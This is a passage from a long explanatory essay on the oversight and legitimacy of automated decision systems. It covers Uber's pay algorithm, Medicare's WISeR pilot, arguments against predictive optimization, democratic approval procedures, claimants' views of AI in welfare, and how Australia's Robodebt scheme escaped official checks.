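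In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Uber drivers' working time includes time spent logged in and available. Uber still pays them only for driving to a passenger and carrying them, so additional waiting drivers cost it very little. In most months since 2023, the drivers in the sample spent more time waiting for the next trip than carrying passengers. Passengers get a car sooner but pay more than they used to.

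The study describes what happened after the change better than it explains why. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed in the same period, and Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting. The OECD's *Uber's AI Pricing Algorithm Increases Fares and Cuts Driver Pay, Studies Find* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the algorithm directly led to lower earnings, which this evidence does not establish. The drivers studied were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and those with grievances may have been more willing to take part. The change in how Uber splits fares is better supported, because it follows directly from the pricing method and appears in Uber's own records.

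According to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Worker Info Exchange commissioned the study, and Uber responded that it did "not recognise the figures". TaxiPoint, a trade publication, quotes Uber as adding that its UK drivers earned more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025. That is about £10,000 each for 100,000 drivers. Uber's total does not address the study's findings because it leaves out how many hours the drivers worked and how much their passengers paid.

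### A Medicare pilot that pays vendors for refusals

Uber profits from software it runs itself, while a US public agency is testing what happens when a vendor's income depends on how much its decisions save the government. The agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older people and some disabled people. On 1 January 2026, it began a pilot called WISeR, in which technology companies check whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the checks apply to treatments provided from 15 January, and the pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

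A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient. Otherwise, the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the agency pays the company for each request that the company rightly refuses. The payment is a share of the average cost of that treatment in the region, adjusted for the accuracy and speed of the company's work. For a refused bill, the share is based on the amount Medicare would have paid. The methodology describes no such payment for an approval.

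The agency knows that this could encourage wrongful refusals, so it has added safeguards. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with another clinician. The company pays for each new review, gets at most one payment per patient for a given treatment, and loses that payment if the refusal is overturned on resubmission or appeal. The agency also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot.

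These are serious protections, but some of them work only if somebody challenges the refusal. Suppose a company earns $400 from each refusal and wrongly refuses 100 patients. If 30 of them get the decision reversed, the company still collects $28,000 from the other 70 refusals, unless an audit finds the mistakes. The clinician who must confirm each refusal also works for the company's side. How well the protections work therefore depends a lot on how many decisions the agency audits and how heavily it penalises errors.

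The pilot has a defensible purpose. In the document inviting companies to apply, CMS puts wasteful spending at about 25% of all health spending. Refusing a useless treatment saves taxpayers money and may spare the patient an unnecessary procedure. The promised speed is a less certain benefit. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) reports that some private Medicare plans approve requests almost instantly when the rules are very clear. Fast approval helps patients who would otherwise have waited longer for it, but not those whose treatment previously needed no approval.

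Refusals also probably don't address the main reason for the rising cost. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, the health policy organisation KFF forecasts a modest effect in the first year. Skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds, account for the vast majority of spending on the services in the pilot, and that spending has grown largely because their average price has gone up. The pilot does not change Medicare's payment rates. KFF based its forecast on past spending, so the pilot's results will be needed to determine how much money it saves and how many patients go without treatment they were entitled to.

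### Who answers for an outsourced decision

Suppose a Medicare patient wants to know why a company refused her treatment. The agency tells patients to ask their doctor and doctors to ask the company. The company can reply that it applied Medicare's rules, which come from statutes, regulations and official coverage decisions. The agency can reply that a licensed clinician confirmed the refusal. Both answers may be accurate, and the patient may still not find anyone who will explain the decision and correct it. She can still appeal and take questions to the agency's helpdesk, so the government remains responsible, but the pilot has made it harder for patients to hold it to account.

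Outsourcing divides both knowledge and blame. A vendor knows how its model works but may never meet the people it affects, while an official who meets them may know only the score. Banks that used SCHUFA's credit scores were in the same position as that official. Spielkamp observes that people who say the computer decided may be expressing helplessness or deliberately misleading the public, and insists that people are responsible in either case.

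A contract can specify who is responsible for explaining and correcting automated decisions. An agency could promise affected people an explanation and a correction, then recover the cost from the vendor if the vendor was at fault. Those people would deal with only one body, and the agency would have a financial reason to find out how the vendor's software works before relying on it.

How an agency pays the company also matters. It could pay a fixed fee for each review, whatever the decision, and deduct money for wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. The company would then gain nothing from an extra refusal. But it might rush the reviews, and it would have less reason to look hard for waste, which is presumably why the agency chose to share the savings. Audits are needed under any payment method, but under some methods the company gains more from errors that the audits miss.

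### Which remedies have evidence behind them

SABRE provides the longest record of governments and companies trying to limit what an operator gains from its own system. Regulators began by investigating the owners of SABRE and similar systems under competition law, then wrote the 1984 rules. The rules reduced open favouritism but left most of the owners' advantage in place. Rezendes warned that no single remedy would cover every problem and that fixing one could make another worse, as had already happened with the increase in booking fees.

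Competition law also suited the SABRE case because the victims were competitors. Eleven of them jointly paid consultants to challenge American's and United's figures. Drivers and patients don't compete with the company that makes decisions about them, and they can rarely afford consultants. In some countries competition law even hinders drivers, because self-employed people who agree on prices can count as a cartel.

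Separating a system from the company that profits from its bias looks more promising. Once the airlines had sold their stakes, they no longer had a system they could use to push competitors' flights down the screen. Internet sales grew in the same years, though, so selling the stakes doesn't explain all of the improvement. A separate system can also still make deals with airlines. In 2021 American sued Sabre, its former system, over the way it displayed tickets. According to Skift (2021), American alleged that the new display misled travel agents into thinking that Delta, which had a deal with Sabre, offered products that American did not.

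American could sue partly because it had a contract. Cranky Flier's *American Sues Sabre to Stop Being Biased and Sloppy*, an article on an airline industry blog, explains that larger airlines have clauses that forbid biased displays, and that American's agreement dates to 1998. Such clauses protect parties with enough bargaining power to demand them. An Uber driver told Binns and colleagues that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". Governments have far more bargaining power when they buy software. The Medicare pilot will test how well contract terms can restrain a vendor.

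The evidence for public ownership is weaker. A public operator has no shareholders to satisfy, but it may be under just as much pressure to save money. The Austrian employment service and the city of Amsterdam, both public bodies, wanted to spend less or spend more selectively. Public ownership would give voters a claim to control the goals of these systems, but voters would still have to exercise that claim.

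By pooling their data, 258 drivers were able to discover how Uber's share varied across fares, which no single driver could have done. Worker Info Exchange worked for years to assemble the data, and often had to complain to regulators or use lawyers before companies handed it over. Binns and colleagues therefore want regulation or collective agreements to require such disclosure. Colorado already makes platforms show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a trip. Since around the end of 2024, Uber has shown its UK drivers a weekly average of its share, which still conceals how the share varies from trip to trip. The study gives no example of drivers using such information to negotiate better pay.

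The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is meant to strengthen workers' position. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law will presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers and their representatives about automated systems that affect pay and working conditions, and a person must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The Dutch fine on Uber concerned such account decisions, while the directive also covers the software that sets pay.

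EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there is hardly any experience of how it works. It does not cover the British drivers in the Oxford study or cap the share of a fare that a platform may keep. Drivers in Paris or Rotterdam may learn how the software calculates their pay and gain the rights of employees, including the right to bargain collectively, but they would still have to win a larger share of the fare from the company.

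## Who should decide whether a system is used?

Whether an operator may use a system at all is a separate question from how the system should work, and the case for political answers is strongest on this question. Drivers who bargain over how software sets their pay have already accepted that the company may use software to set it. A benefits office that made no errors would still owe claimants an explanation of why it, or the vendor that built its software, has the right to make decisions about them.

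### A good decision and the right to make it

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, ask why some people in a society of equals may hold power over others. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they separate who exercises power from how and for what ends. Legitimacy concerns who may hold power, whereas accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how someone uses it.

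Being able to make better decisions for someone is different from having the right to make them. For example, a friend may spend impulsively and lose money on risky investments. Someone who invests well and cares about the friend would make better decisions about the friend's money, but that doesn't entitle them to take over the friend's bank account.

Stone and Mittelstadt think that other writers on automated decisions miss this point in two ways. Some treat legitimacy as public acceptance, a usage that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. But the public can be wrong, as it was about Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. The public is especially likely to misjudge automated systems, because vendors keep many of them secret, statistics look objective, and people stop questioning what they deal with every day. Others treat legitimacy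 as good results, which suggests that any operator with fair and accurate software has earned the right to use it.

The results of using a system still matter, even when it was not properly authorised. Apartheid South Africa had no right to rule, but Stone and Mittelstadt accept that it was justified in enforcing its law against murder. By the same reasoning, a city might be right to keep an unauthorised system running for a while if switching it off would leave people without their benefits.

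The argument also doesn't require a vote on every piece of software. Legislatures have already allowed employers to hire and insurers to set premiums, and Stone and Mittelstadt assume that such powers need no second approval. They are concerned with cases where automation gives power to someone new or changes what an existing decision-maker can do. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, influenced how courts treated defendants through its choices about what counts as high risk, but unlike a magistrate, it had not been appointed by law.

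When little is at stake, people's consent can give a vendor or an agency the right to decide whether a system is used. But a defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores, and poor people's consent would mean the least because they have the fewest alternatives. The philosopher John Rawls instead justifies power with reasons that no reasonable person would reject. Such reasons may establish that a benefits office must treat citizens as equals, but reasonable people will still disagree about how many honest claimants it may investigate to find one fraud.

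Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. They don't promise that it will produce fairer decisions. They admit that rich and poor citizens never have equal influence in practice, but argue that legitimacy comes in degrees. However, they don't say how unequal influence can become before a vote confers no legitimacy.

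### The case against predicting what individuals will do

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticizes a large class of systems on different grounds, arguing that they fail to do what their developers promise. The paper defines "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction.

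A college that predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions fits the definition. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score does not, because people wrote the rule. Nor does a college that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers, because the model copies past judgements. Amsterdam's Smart Check is a borderline case, since it was trained on whether city staff had considered an application worth investigating. The Australian aged care tool falls outside the definition because it applies fixed rules. Wang and colleagues don't claim that every system outside the definition is acceptable.

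They list seven flaws and illustrate many of them with a fictional American state, West Dakota. The state abolishes the minimum driving age and licenses anyone who passes a driving test and, according to a model, is unlikely to have an accident within a year.

1. *A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.* A model may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring won't help if she is leaving because she plans to move to another city.
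2. *The target may not measure what matters.* Accidents are rare, so West Dakota's developers use speeding violations as a proxy.
3. *The training data may not resemble the people scored.* The West Dakota data contain no drivers under 16. A real tool, the Public Safety Assessment, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.
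4. *Social outcomes are hard to predict.* Researchers found that a simple model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
5. *Technical corrections cannot remove unequal performance.* They leave the conflict between fairness measures in place, along with the social conditions that cause different base rates.
6. *Proper appeals use up the savings.* Explaining decisions and reviewing complaints takes staff, and developers sell these systems as a way to need fewer staff.
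7. *People adapt to the system.* Families in West Dakota move to neighbourhoods that improve their children's scores. A real proposal would have allocated kidneys by how long patients were likely to live after a transplant. People whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of getting one, and so less reason to look after their kidneys. This was one reason for its rejection.

To see how common these flaws are, Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They chose eight that were still in use, widespread and sufficiently documented, and that seriously affected people. The eight, listed on the project's website, are COMPAS; Allegheny County's child-welfare score; the American health score that predicted spending; tools used in hiring, lending and life insurance; and tools that predict student dropout and suicide risk.

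Wang and colleagues checked eight systems for seven flaws. Of the 56 combinations, they found concrete evidence for 22 and partial or circumstantial evidence for the other 34, including all seven for the life insurance tool. They attribute the gaps to secretive developers and a lack of outside research. That may be right, but missing evidence does not establish a flaw. They also picked prominent systems, some of which had become known through scandals. The case against systems they did not examine therefore depends mostly on their reasoning about how developers build any such model.

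*Against Predictive Optimization* concludes that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate". It argues that developers and operators should have to show how they avoid the seven flaws, and offers 27 questions for them to answer. At present, critics have to prove harm one system at a time. For example, Epic, a health technology company, sold American hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis and claimed a score of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of hospitals used it before a 2021 study measured 0.63. The summary of the paper's final version (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) dropped the phrase "presumptively illegitimate" and said that these systems "fail on their own terms", but still placed the burden of evidence on developers.

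Stone and Mittelstadt object that this argument is about results, and that a vendor who overcame all seven flaws might take it as permission to decide. They acknowledge that Wang and colleagues treat accuracy, fairness and efficiency as minimum conditions, not sufficient ones. Another problem with judging systems by their stated goals is that a vendor who promised very little would easily pass the test.

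Wang and colleagues would apply their standard more strictly to governments, to operators people cannot avoid, and to systems that impose burdens such as detention. A travel agency that predicts who may want a holiday and sends them advertisements would have little to justify.

### Would human decisions pass the same test?

Many alternatives to automated decision systems would fail the same tests. A judge who estimates whether a defendant will return to court is also making a prediction, and faces the same limits and the same conflict between fairness measures. New York's judges ranked defendants by risk less accurately than a model did. Job applicants rehearse for interviews just as they fill their CVs with the keywords that software scans for. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is inconsistent, biased and expensive, and that the written rules of welfare programmes often have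 vague aims that nobody has tested.

Barocas and Narayanan, who also worked on *Against Predictive Optimization*, answer this objection with Moritz Hardt in the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023). They argue that automated systems should be compared with a bureaucracy, not with one person's judgement. Institutions adopted written rules, fixed responsibilities, stated reasons and appeals because they knew that individual officials were biased and hard to understand. If software replaces a bureaucracy, the claim that people cannot explain themselves either does not justify dropping those protections.

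The chapter adds that a rule can be consistent and still arbitrary, as when a coach picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Software also cannot take account of facts its designers did not expect. In one American programme that provided carers for ill people, an assessor recorded no foot problems for one person because that person was an amputee.

This is a good argument for keeping a well-run office, but many offices are not well run. A Boston Review (2024) review of *Algorithms for the People*, by the political theorist and British Labour MP Josh Simons, makes this point. Simons imagines software displacing an empathetic caseworker who has studied the history of racism in American welfare. The review contrasts this caseworker with those described by the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, who join police in searching families' homes, usually without a warrant. It concludes that keeping the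 old system is as much a political choice as adopting a new one.

So a presumption against software is not enough when the office it would replace has the same faults. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including doing without it, would leave its faults in place or cause other serious harm. There are more alternatives than a model or an official. A college could set a minimum standard and draw lots among everyone who meets it, openly acknowledging that nobody can predict who will do best. A lottery would be a poor way to decide who waits for trial in jail, though. A government could return to broad published categories, such as age groups for vaccination.

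The presumption works best as a rule about who must produce the evidence. The operator and vendor have the records, so it makes sense for them to test a system before it is used on people. For the same reason, an agency should have to publish how often its officials get decisions wrong.

### Green's two stages

Green doubts that human review can make a bad system safe, and proposes requiring agencies to complete a procedure before they use software in important decisions.

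In the first stage, the agency writes a report. It starts by checking whether the proposed use crosses a "red line", such as a violation of fundamental rights. If not, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the software. Trust requires rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, a target that measures the right thing, openness about the code and data, and stricter proof when errors do more damage. The two judgements together suggest who should decide:

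| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy software | Software decides, alone or nearly so | People decide, with software only where research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy software | People decide, with software only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If officials will work with the software, the agency must also show that they can use it well. Researchers first run quick experiments with members of the public, then test the officials themselves. The agency may go ahead only if both suggest that decisions will improve, and it needs a plan for monitoring those decisions afterwards, for example by checking officials' overrides for racial disparities.

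The second stage is public approval. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments that want surveillance technology to report to the elected council on its uses, effects and governance. The council publishes the report, discusses it at an open meeting and votes. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency announces a proposed rule, invites comments, and explains how the final rule takes them into account.

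The Australian aged care tool would have failed at the first stage, because officials never trialled it. The Austrian employment service might have written a respectable report on its model's accuracy, but at the second stage someone accountable to voters would have had to say whether the middle group should get most of the money.

People disagree about how much discretion a decision needs, so Green's table is less decisive than it looks. The Australian government, for example, took away assessors' power to override because it wanted less discretion. The two forms of public approval also differ in strength. Cambridge's council can refuse a proposal, while an agency that has invited comments can answer them and then proceed as planned.

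### Registers, independent supervisors and citizens' assemblies

*Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) sets out two levels of democratic control over AI. The "weak" level covers only governments' own use and has three requirements. Citizens must be able to find out that a system exists and its purpose, for instance through public registers like those in Helsinki and Amsterdam. A law must specifically authorise the use, so that an agency can't buy a predictive model the way it would buy word-processing software. Someone independent of the executive must enforce the rules.

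The third requirement is adapted from Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, who wanted a separate branch of government to audit and censure officials. Taiwan has such a branch, the Control Yuan. For other countries, Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests an agency whose board the legislature appoints and can dismiss only for good cause. The agency could stop a system, restrict it or order changes to it.

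"Strong" control extends to private companies and gives the people affected a direct part in decisions. A national citizens' assembly would set the general purposes for which operators may use AI, and a successor would meet periodically to consider whether new technology called for changes. Other assemblies would make binding rules for particular fields. One on aged care might include older people, care home managers and staff, and home carers. The assemblies would decide which uses to allow and, sometimes, how operators may use a system in a given place, but they would not have to choose a model or write code. In an Amazon warehouse, for example, general rules on tracking could apply alongside supervision by workers' representatives, and the company might have to track parcels instead of people.

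Simons's proposals, as Boston Review describes them, have similar aims. An "AI Equality Act" would require institutions that use predictive tools to show they have made reasonable efforts not to deepen inequality, and in some contexts to reduce it. Nobody would first have to prove that their own rights had been violated. Companies such as Meta and Google might become "democratic utilities", with citizens helping to design and govern them. Simons also wants citizens to take part at every step and keep revising a system's goals. The reviewer doubts that assemblies and better procedures would be enough to overcome companies' interest in profit, and the same doubt applies to Bogiatzis-Gibbons's strong form.

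### Bans and refusal

Some critics think certain uses should be ruled out altogether, not put through a better approval procedure. Making facial recognition more accurate, for instance, also makes it better at following people through a city. Green accepts this argument and notes that numerous American jurisdictions have banned or suspended police use of facial recognition and predictive policing. Amsterdam's Participation Council took a similar position when it advised the city not to build Smart Check. Bogiatzis-Gibbons asks data scientists themselves to turn down projects that would make democratic control harder.

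A ban has practical advantages over case-by-case approval. An agency that loses a vote can revise its report and try again, and volunteers must then read the new version and attend another meeting. With a ban, volunteers avoid this repeated work, and vendors know in advance what not to develop.

It is difficult to decide how much to prohibit. A ban on predicting anything about individual benefit claimants could also rule out searching for people who are missing out on benefits, as Hans de Zwart suggests doing. A ban only on scoring claimants for fraud investigations would still allow those searches. A ban is also an exercise of power over others, so by Stone and Mittelstadt's reasoning the people who impose it need authority too.

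### How a software setting can act as a rule

An approval procedure may miss changes to software that an agency already uses. Eli Talbert, a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer, argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (2026) that such changes can make policy without anyone announcing it. His example is eCAT, which examiners at the US Social Security Administration must use for initial decisions on disability claims. *Electronic Case Analysis Tool*, an entry in the US government's data catalogue, describes eCAT as helping users document, analyse and decide these claims.

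Regulations divide the decision into five steps. eCAT takes examiners through them on a series of screens with required fields, then produces a standard explanation of the decision, which judges read if the claimant appeals. The order of the screens and the options on them affect which arguments appear in that explanation. If the software offers no way to record a lawful argument, a judge cannot tell from the file whether the examiner rejected it or never had the chance to make it.

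Talbert's example of a change is technical. In version 9.0, the agency configured eCAT so that examiners could not decide a claim on Rule 204.00 alone. The rule is part of a set of guidelines that the agency published in its regulations in 1979. According to the Social Security Administration's *The Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024), the guidelines are meant to make decisions at the fifth step more consistent. At that step, the examiner asks whether there are enough jobs that the claimant could adjust to. Rule 204.00 covers limitations other than those of physical strength, such as mental illness or poor eyesight. The agency changed how examiners could apply the rule without amending the regulation.

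This is a weaker example of hidden policymaking than it first appears, because the setting matches written policy. The Social Security Administration tells examiners that Rule 204.00 "never directs a determination" and serves only as a framework for one. The setting may also have protected some claimants from a refusal in which nobody considered whether suitable jobs existed. Examiners can still refuse a claim under the rule. In one example from the agency's *Using Rule 204.00 as a Framework for a Determination* (2016), a claimant has mental and visual impairments and cannot work with the public, but the examiner refuses the claim after finding that most unskilled work is still open to them.

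eCAT does show how easily an agency could make a less defensible change. The agency could use the same kind of setting to block a lawful argument, and the public would have no chance to comment. Talbert considers a case from immigration enforcement stronger. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed its risk assessment software's option to recommend release, and one study estimated that this cut releases by half.

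American agencies must usually invite public comment before adopting a binding rule, but not for rules about their internal procedures. Talbert would treat software as a binding rule if officials must use it in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests, it restricts lawful lines of reasoning across cases, and its output becomes part of the record that courts review. Agencies would then have to disclose the features that restrict reasoning and consider whether major changes need public comment. Minor changes to screens and threshold changes that made little difference to results would be exempt. The Rule 204.00 setting probably would not count as a binding rule under this test, because the agency did not regard the reasoning that the setting blocked as permissible.

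### Delay and lack of expertise

Approval takes time, and people may suffer while they wait for a useful system. If new software could cut the wait for a benefit from eight weeks to four, claimants would wait four weeks longer than necessary during a year of hearings. *Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2023) argues that broad public participation in AI governance duplicates existing institutions and uses so many resources that it leads to injustices. Stone and Mittelstadt disagree with Himmelreich about whether AI creates a new need for legitimacy, but they also prefer existing legislatures and regulators to new bodies. Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants assemblies but would limit their number because they are costly.

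Delaying a system until it is approved is easiest to justify when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. A city can switch off a confusing chatbot the next morning, but switching off a fraud detection system doesn't undo the months a family spent under suspicion. Even for serious decisions, voting every time a developer retrains a model would be impractical, so any approval has to state which changes require a new vote.

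One objection is that voters and councillors don't understand the software. Stone and Mittelstadt answer with the example of insurance. Parliaments and regulators decide who may sell it, how much capital a company needs and which kinds of discrimination to forbid, but they let insurers set individual premiums. Similarly, elected bodies could set the limits of an automated system and leave engineers to work within them.

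But the limits can be technical. A councillor voting on Amsterdam's fairness measure, for example, would have needed someone to explain in plain numbers that honest applicants could still face unequal chances of being flagged. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests giving assemblies a secretariat drawn from several disciplines or letting them cross-examine competing experts, so that no single expert steers the result.

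### Who takes part

People who attend public meetings tend to have free time, confidence and a strong opinion, and a mother with two jobs is unlikely to attend. Organizers can instead choose members of an assembly at random, but the group may then include very few people who depend on the system. They can also reserve seats for advocacy groups, but these groups have interests of their own. Bogiatzis-Gibbons does not settle which method to use, and notes that young children and some vulnerable adults would need others to speak for them whichever method is used.

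In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions. Tech Policy Press' *The Participatory Turn* sets "an informed, meaningful, and powerful say over technology" as the standard for participation. Many consultations would fail to meet it because the operator can ignore the result. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that companies can use the appearance of democracy to avoid regulation, citing Meta's Oversight Board. The board's rules refer to "people" instead of customers, but the public has very little part in it.

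### What benefit recipients think of AI in welfare

A fully representative vote can also go wrong if the majority doesn't depend on the system and misjudges what the minority wants. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, tested this with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain.

Their first survey had 987 American participants, 20% of whom received welfare benefits. Participants compared a public servant who took eight weeks to decide a claim with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30% more claims. For each of 36 combinations of speed and error, they marked a preference on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, and others answered as they thought someone in the other group (claimants or non-claimants)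 would.

On average, people who answered for themselves would accept a 2.4 percentage point increase in wrongful rejections for each week saved. But in all 36 combinations, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the scale. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points, while claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points.

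In the second survey, Dong and colleagues asked 1,462 people in Britain, 48% of whom received Universal Credit, about this benefit for people on low incomes. This time, they paid participants for correctly guessing the other group's answers.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrongful rejections accepted per week saved | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| How much less willing claimants were to use AI | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
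| Non-claimants' overestimate of claimants' willingness | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Claimants' underestimate of non-claimants' willingness | 4.8 points | 0.9 points (not statistically significant) |

Even with money at stake, non-claimants misjudged claimants. Having claimed other benefits in the past or knowing a current claimant did not clearly help. Telling participants that claimants could ask for redress after an unfair rejection did not significantly change their preferences. In a third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants gave accuracy similar weight, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Yet governments often present speed as the benefit to claimants.

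The differences between claimants and non-claimants are real but small. When British participants compared an AI with an equally fast and accurate public servant, the standard deviation of their answers was 28.7 points, about five times the average gap between the two groups. Many claimants must therefore be more open to AI than many non-claimants. The choices were hypothetical, and by Stone and Mittelstadt's reasoning, a survey of what people accept cannot establish who has the right to decide.

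The results still show a problem with following the average, which is closer to the views of people who don't receive benefits. In a country where a fifth of people receive benefits and claimants score 5.9 points lower than non-claimants, the national average is about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 above the claimants'. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) calls for development processes that include vulnerable groups directly.

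Giving benefit claimants a larger say because a system affects them more would leave the taxpayers who fund the benefits with less than an equal say. But if every citizen has the same say, claimants will usually lose when they disagree with everyone else. A legislature could keep equal votes for the general policy and protect claimants with rights that no ordinary majority can remove, such as protection from discrimination and a proper appeal. It could also reserve seats for claimants on the body that approves a system. Claimants in those seats would need a vote on the decision, unlike the members of Amsterdam's Participation Council, who could only give advice.

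## Do political institutions oversee these systems well?

Giving benefit claimants a vote on the body that approves a system protects them only if that body can find out what the system does and is willing to stop it. Political oversight should therefore be judged by the same measures as a fairness test: which harmful systems it catches, how long it takes, and which it wrongly passes. Australia and the Netherlands have independent courts, a free press and ombudsmen, yet both governments ran harmful schemes for years.

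### How Robodebt turned wages into debts

Robodebt was a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services started in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, gives an unusually clear account of what happened. The department checked records as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, comparing the income people had reported while on benefits with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the department assumed that they had earned the annual income evenly through the year.

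Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so this assumption could create a debt where none existed. Under simplified rules, suppose a student gets $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She studies for half the year, earns nothing and receives 13 payments, or $6,500. Then she stops claiming and takes a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

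Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. On that figure, she was entitled to only

$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

in each fortnight she claimed, or $650 in all. The department would demand the other $5,850. Averaging has moved half of her wages into months when she had no job. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the commission, notes that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

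Officials went ahead with Robodebt despite earlier evidence that averaging produced inaccurate debts. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes an internal analysis from 2014, in which just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand. Some of the differences may have been small, but this technical test was still a clear warning.

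Averaging requires neither machine learning nor a computer. Before Robodebt, staff used it occasionally, usually with the claimant's agreement and other evidence of a steady income. The new policy dropped that evidence and left people to disprove the debt. Averaging increased sharply in July 2015, a year before the online system opened, when staff were still processing cases manually. In 2017 the minister added a manual step before averaging, but over the next three financial years the department used averaging to calculate between 52% and 66% of debts.

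Human review did not fix the error, because staff applied the same faulty rule as the software. Holmes still considered the removal of people from the process a key cause of the harm. These findings are compatible, because the rule produced false debts and automation let the department pursue far more people than its staff could have handled.

### Who knew that the scheme was unlawful

Human Services paid the benefits, but another department, Social Services, was responsible for the law. In June 2014 staff at Human Services proposed the scheme and wrote that legislation did not prevent it, citing a section that allowed averaging only in specific circumstances. According to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that the plan was inconsistent with legislation.

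Social Services passed on its objections in January 2015. Human Services responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from the draft briefing for the minister, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister. The version Morrison signed that February still included advice that the law would have to change. In March the proposal went to the cabinet's spending committee with an assurance that the department would not change how it assessed income.

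Holmes concluded that one senior official had set out to mislead cabinet. She found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why new legislation was no longer needed. Morrison testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice, but Holmes rejected this testimony as untrue. She found no evidence that the two officials behind the original idea had known in 2014 that this use of averaging was unlawful.

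The motive was financial, as the government had budgeted for savings of 4.77 billion Australian dollars and officials knew how much ministers wanted them. Holmes describes a culture in which staff did not want to deliver bad news. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department, far more than the budget had assumed. Officials wrote a briefing on the results for Campbell but did not send it.

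### Why the checks failed

By January 2017 the press was reporting many complaints about the scheme. The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, made the online system easier to use but left averaging in place. In Holmes's view, he abused his power by using information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism. By July he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

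The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017 and asked Social Services for its legal advice. The department at first withheld the 2014 advice, then handed it over with a false explanation that Human Services had changed the plan to address the legal concerns. The Ombudsman relied heavily on a written assurance from the head of Social Services that the scheme was lawful, and both departments later quoted his report in their defence.

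In 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a section on the scheme's legality. The new head of Human Services, Renée Leon, wrote to him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed the section. Less than three weeks after her letter, Leon received draft advice from government lawyers that a claimant challenging averaging had good prospects of winning, but she did not correct what she had told him. The Ombudsman's two investigations therefore harmed claimants by giving an unlawful scheme an independent endorsement.

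People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, correctly ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level. An appeal would have made the question public, but the department did not appeal. Other claimants and many of Carney's fellow members did not know about the decision, and the department continued to average everyone else's income.

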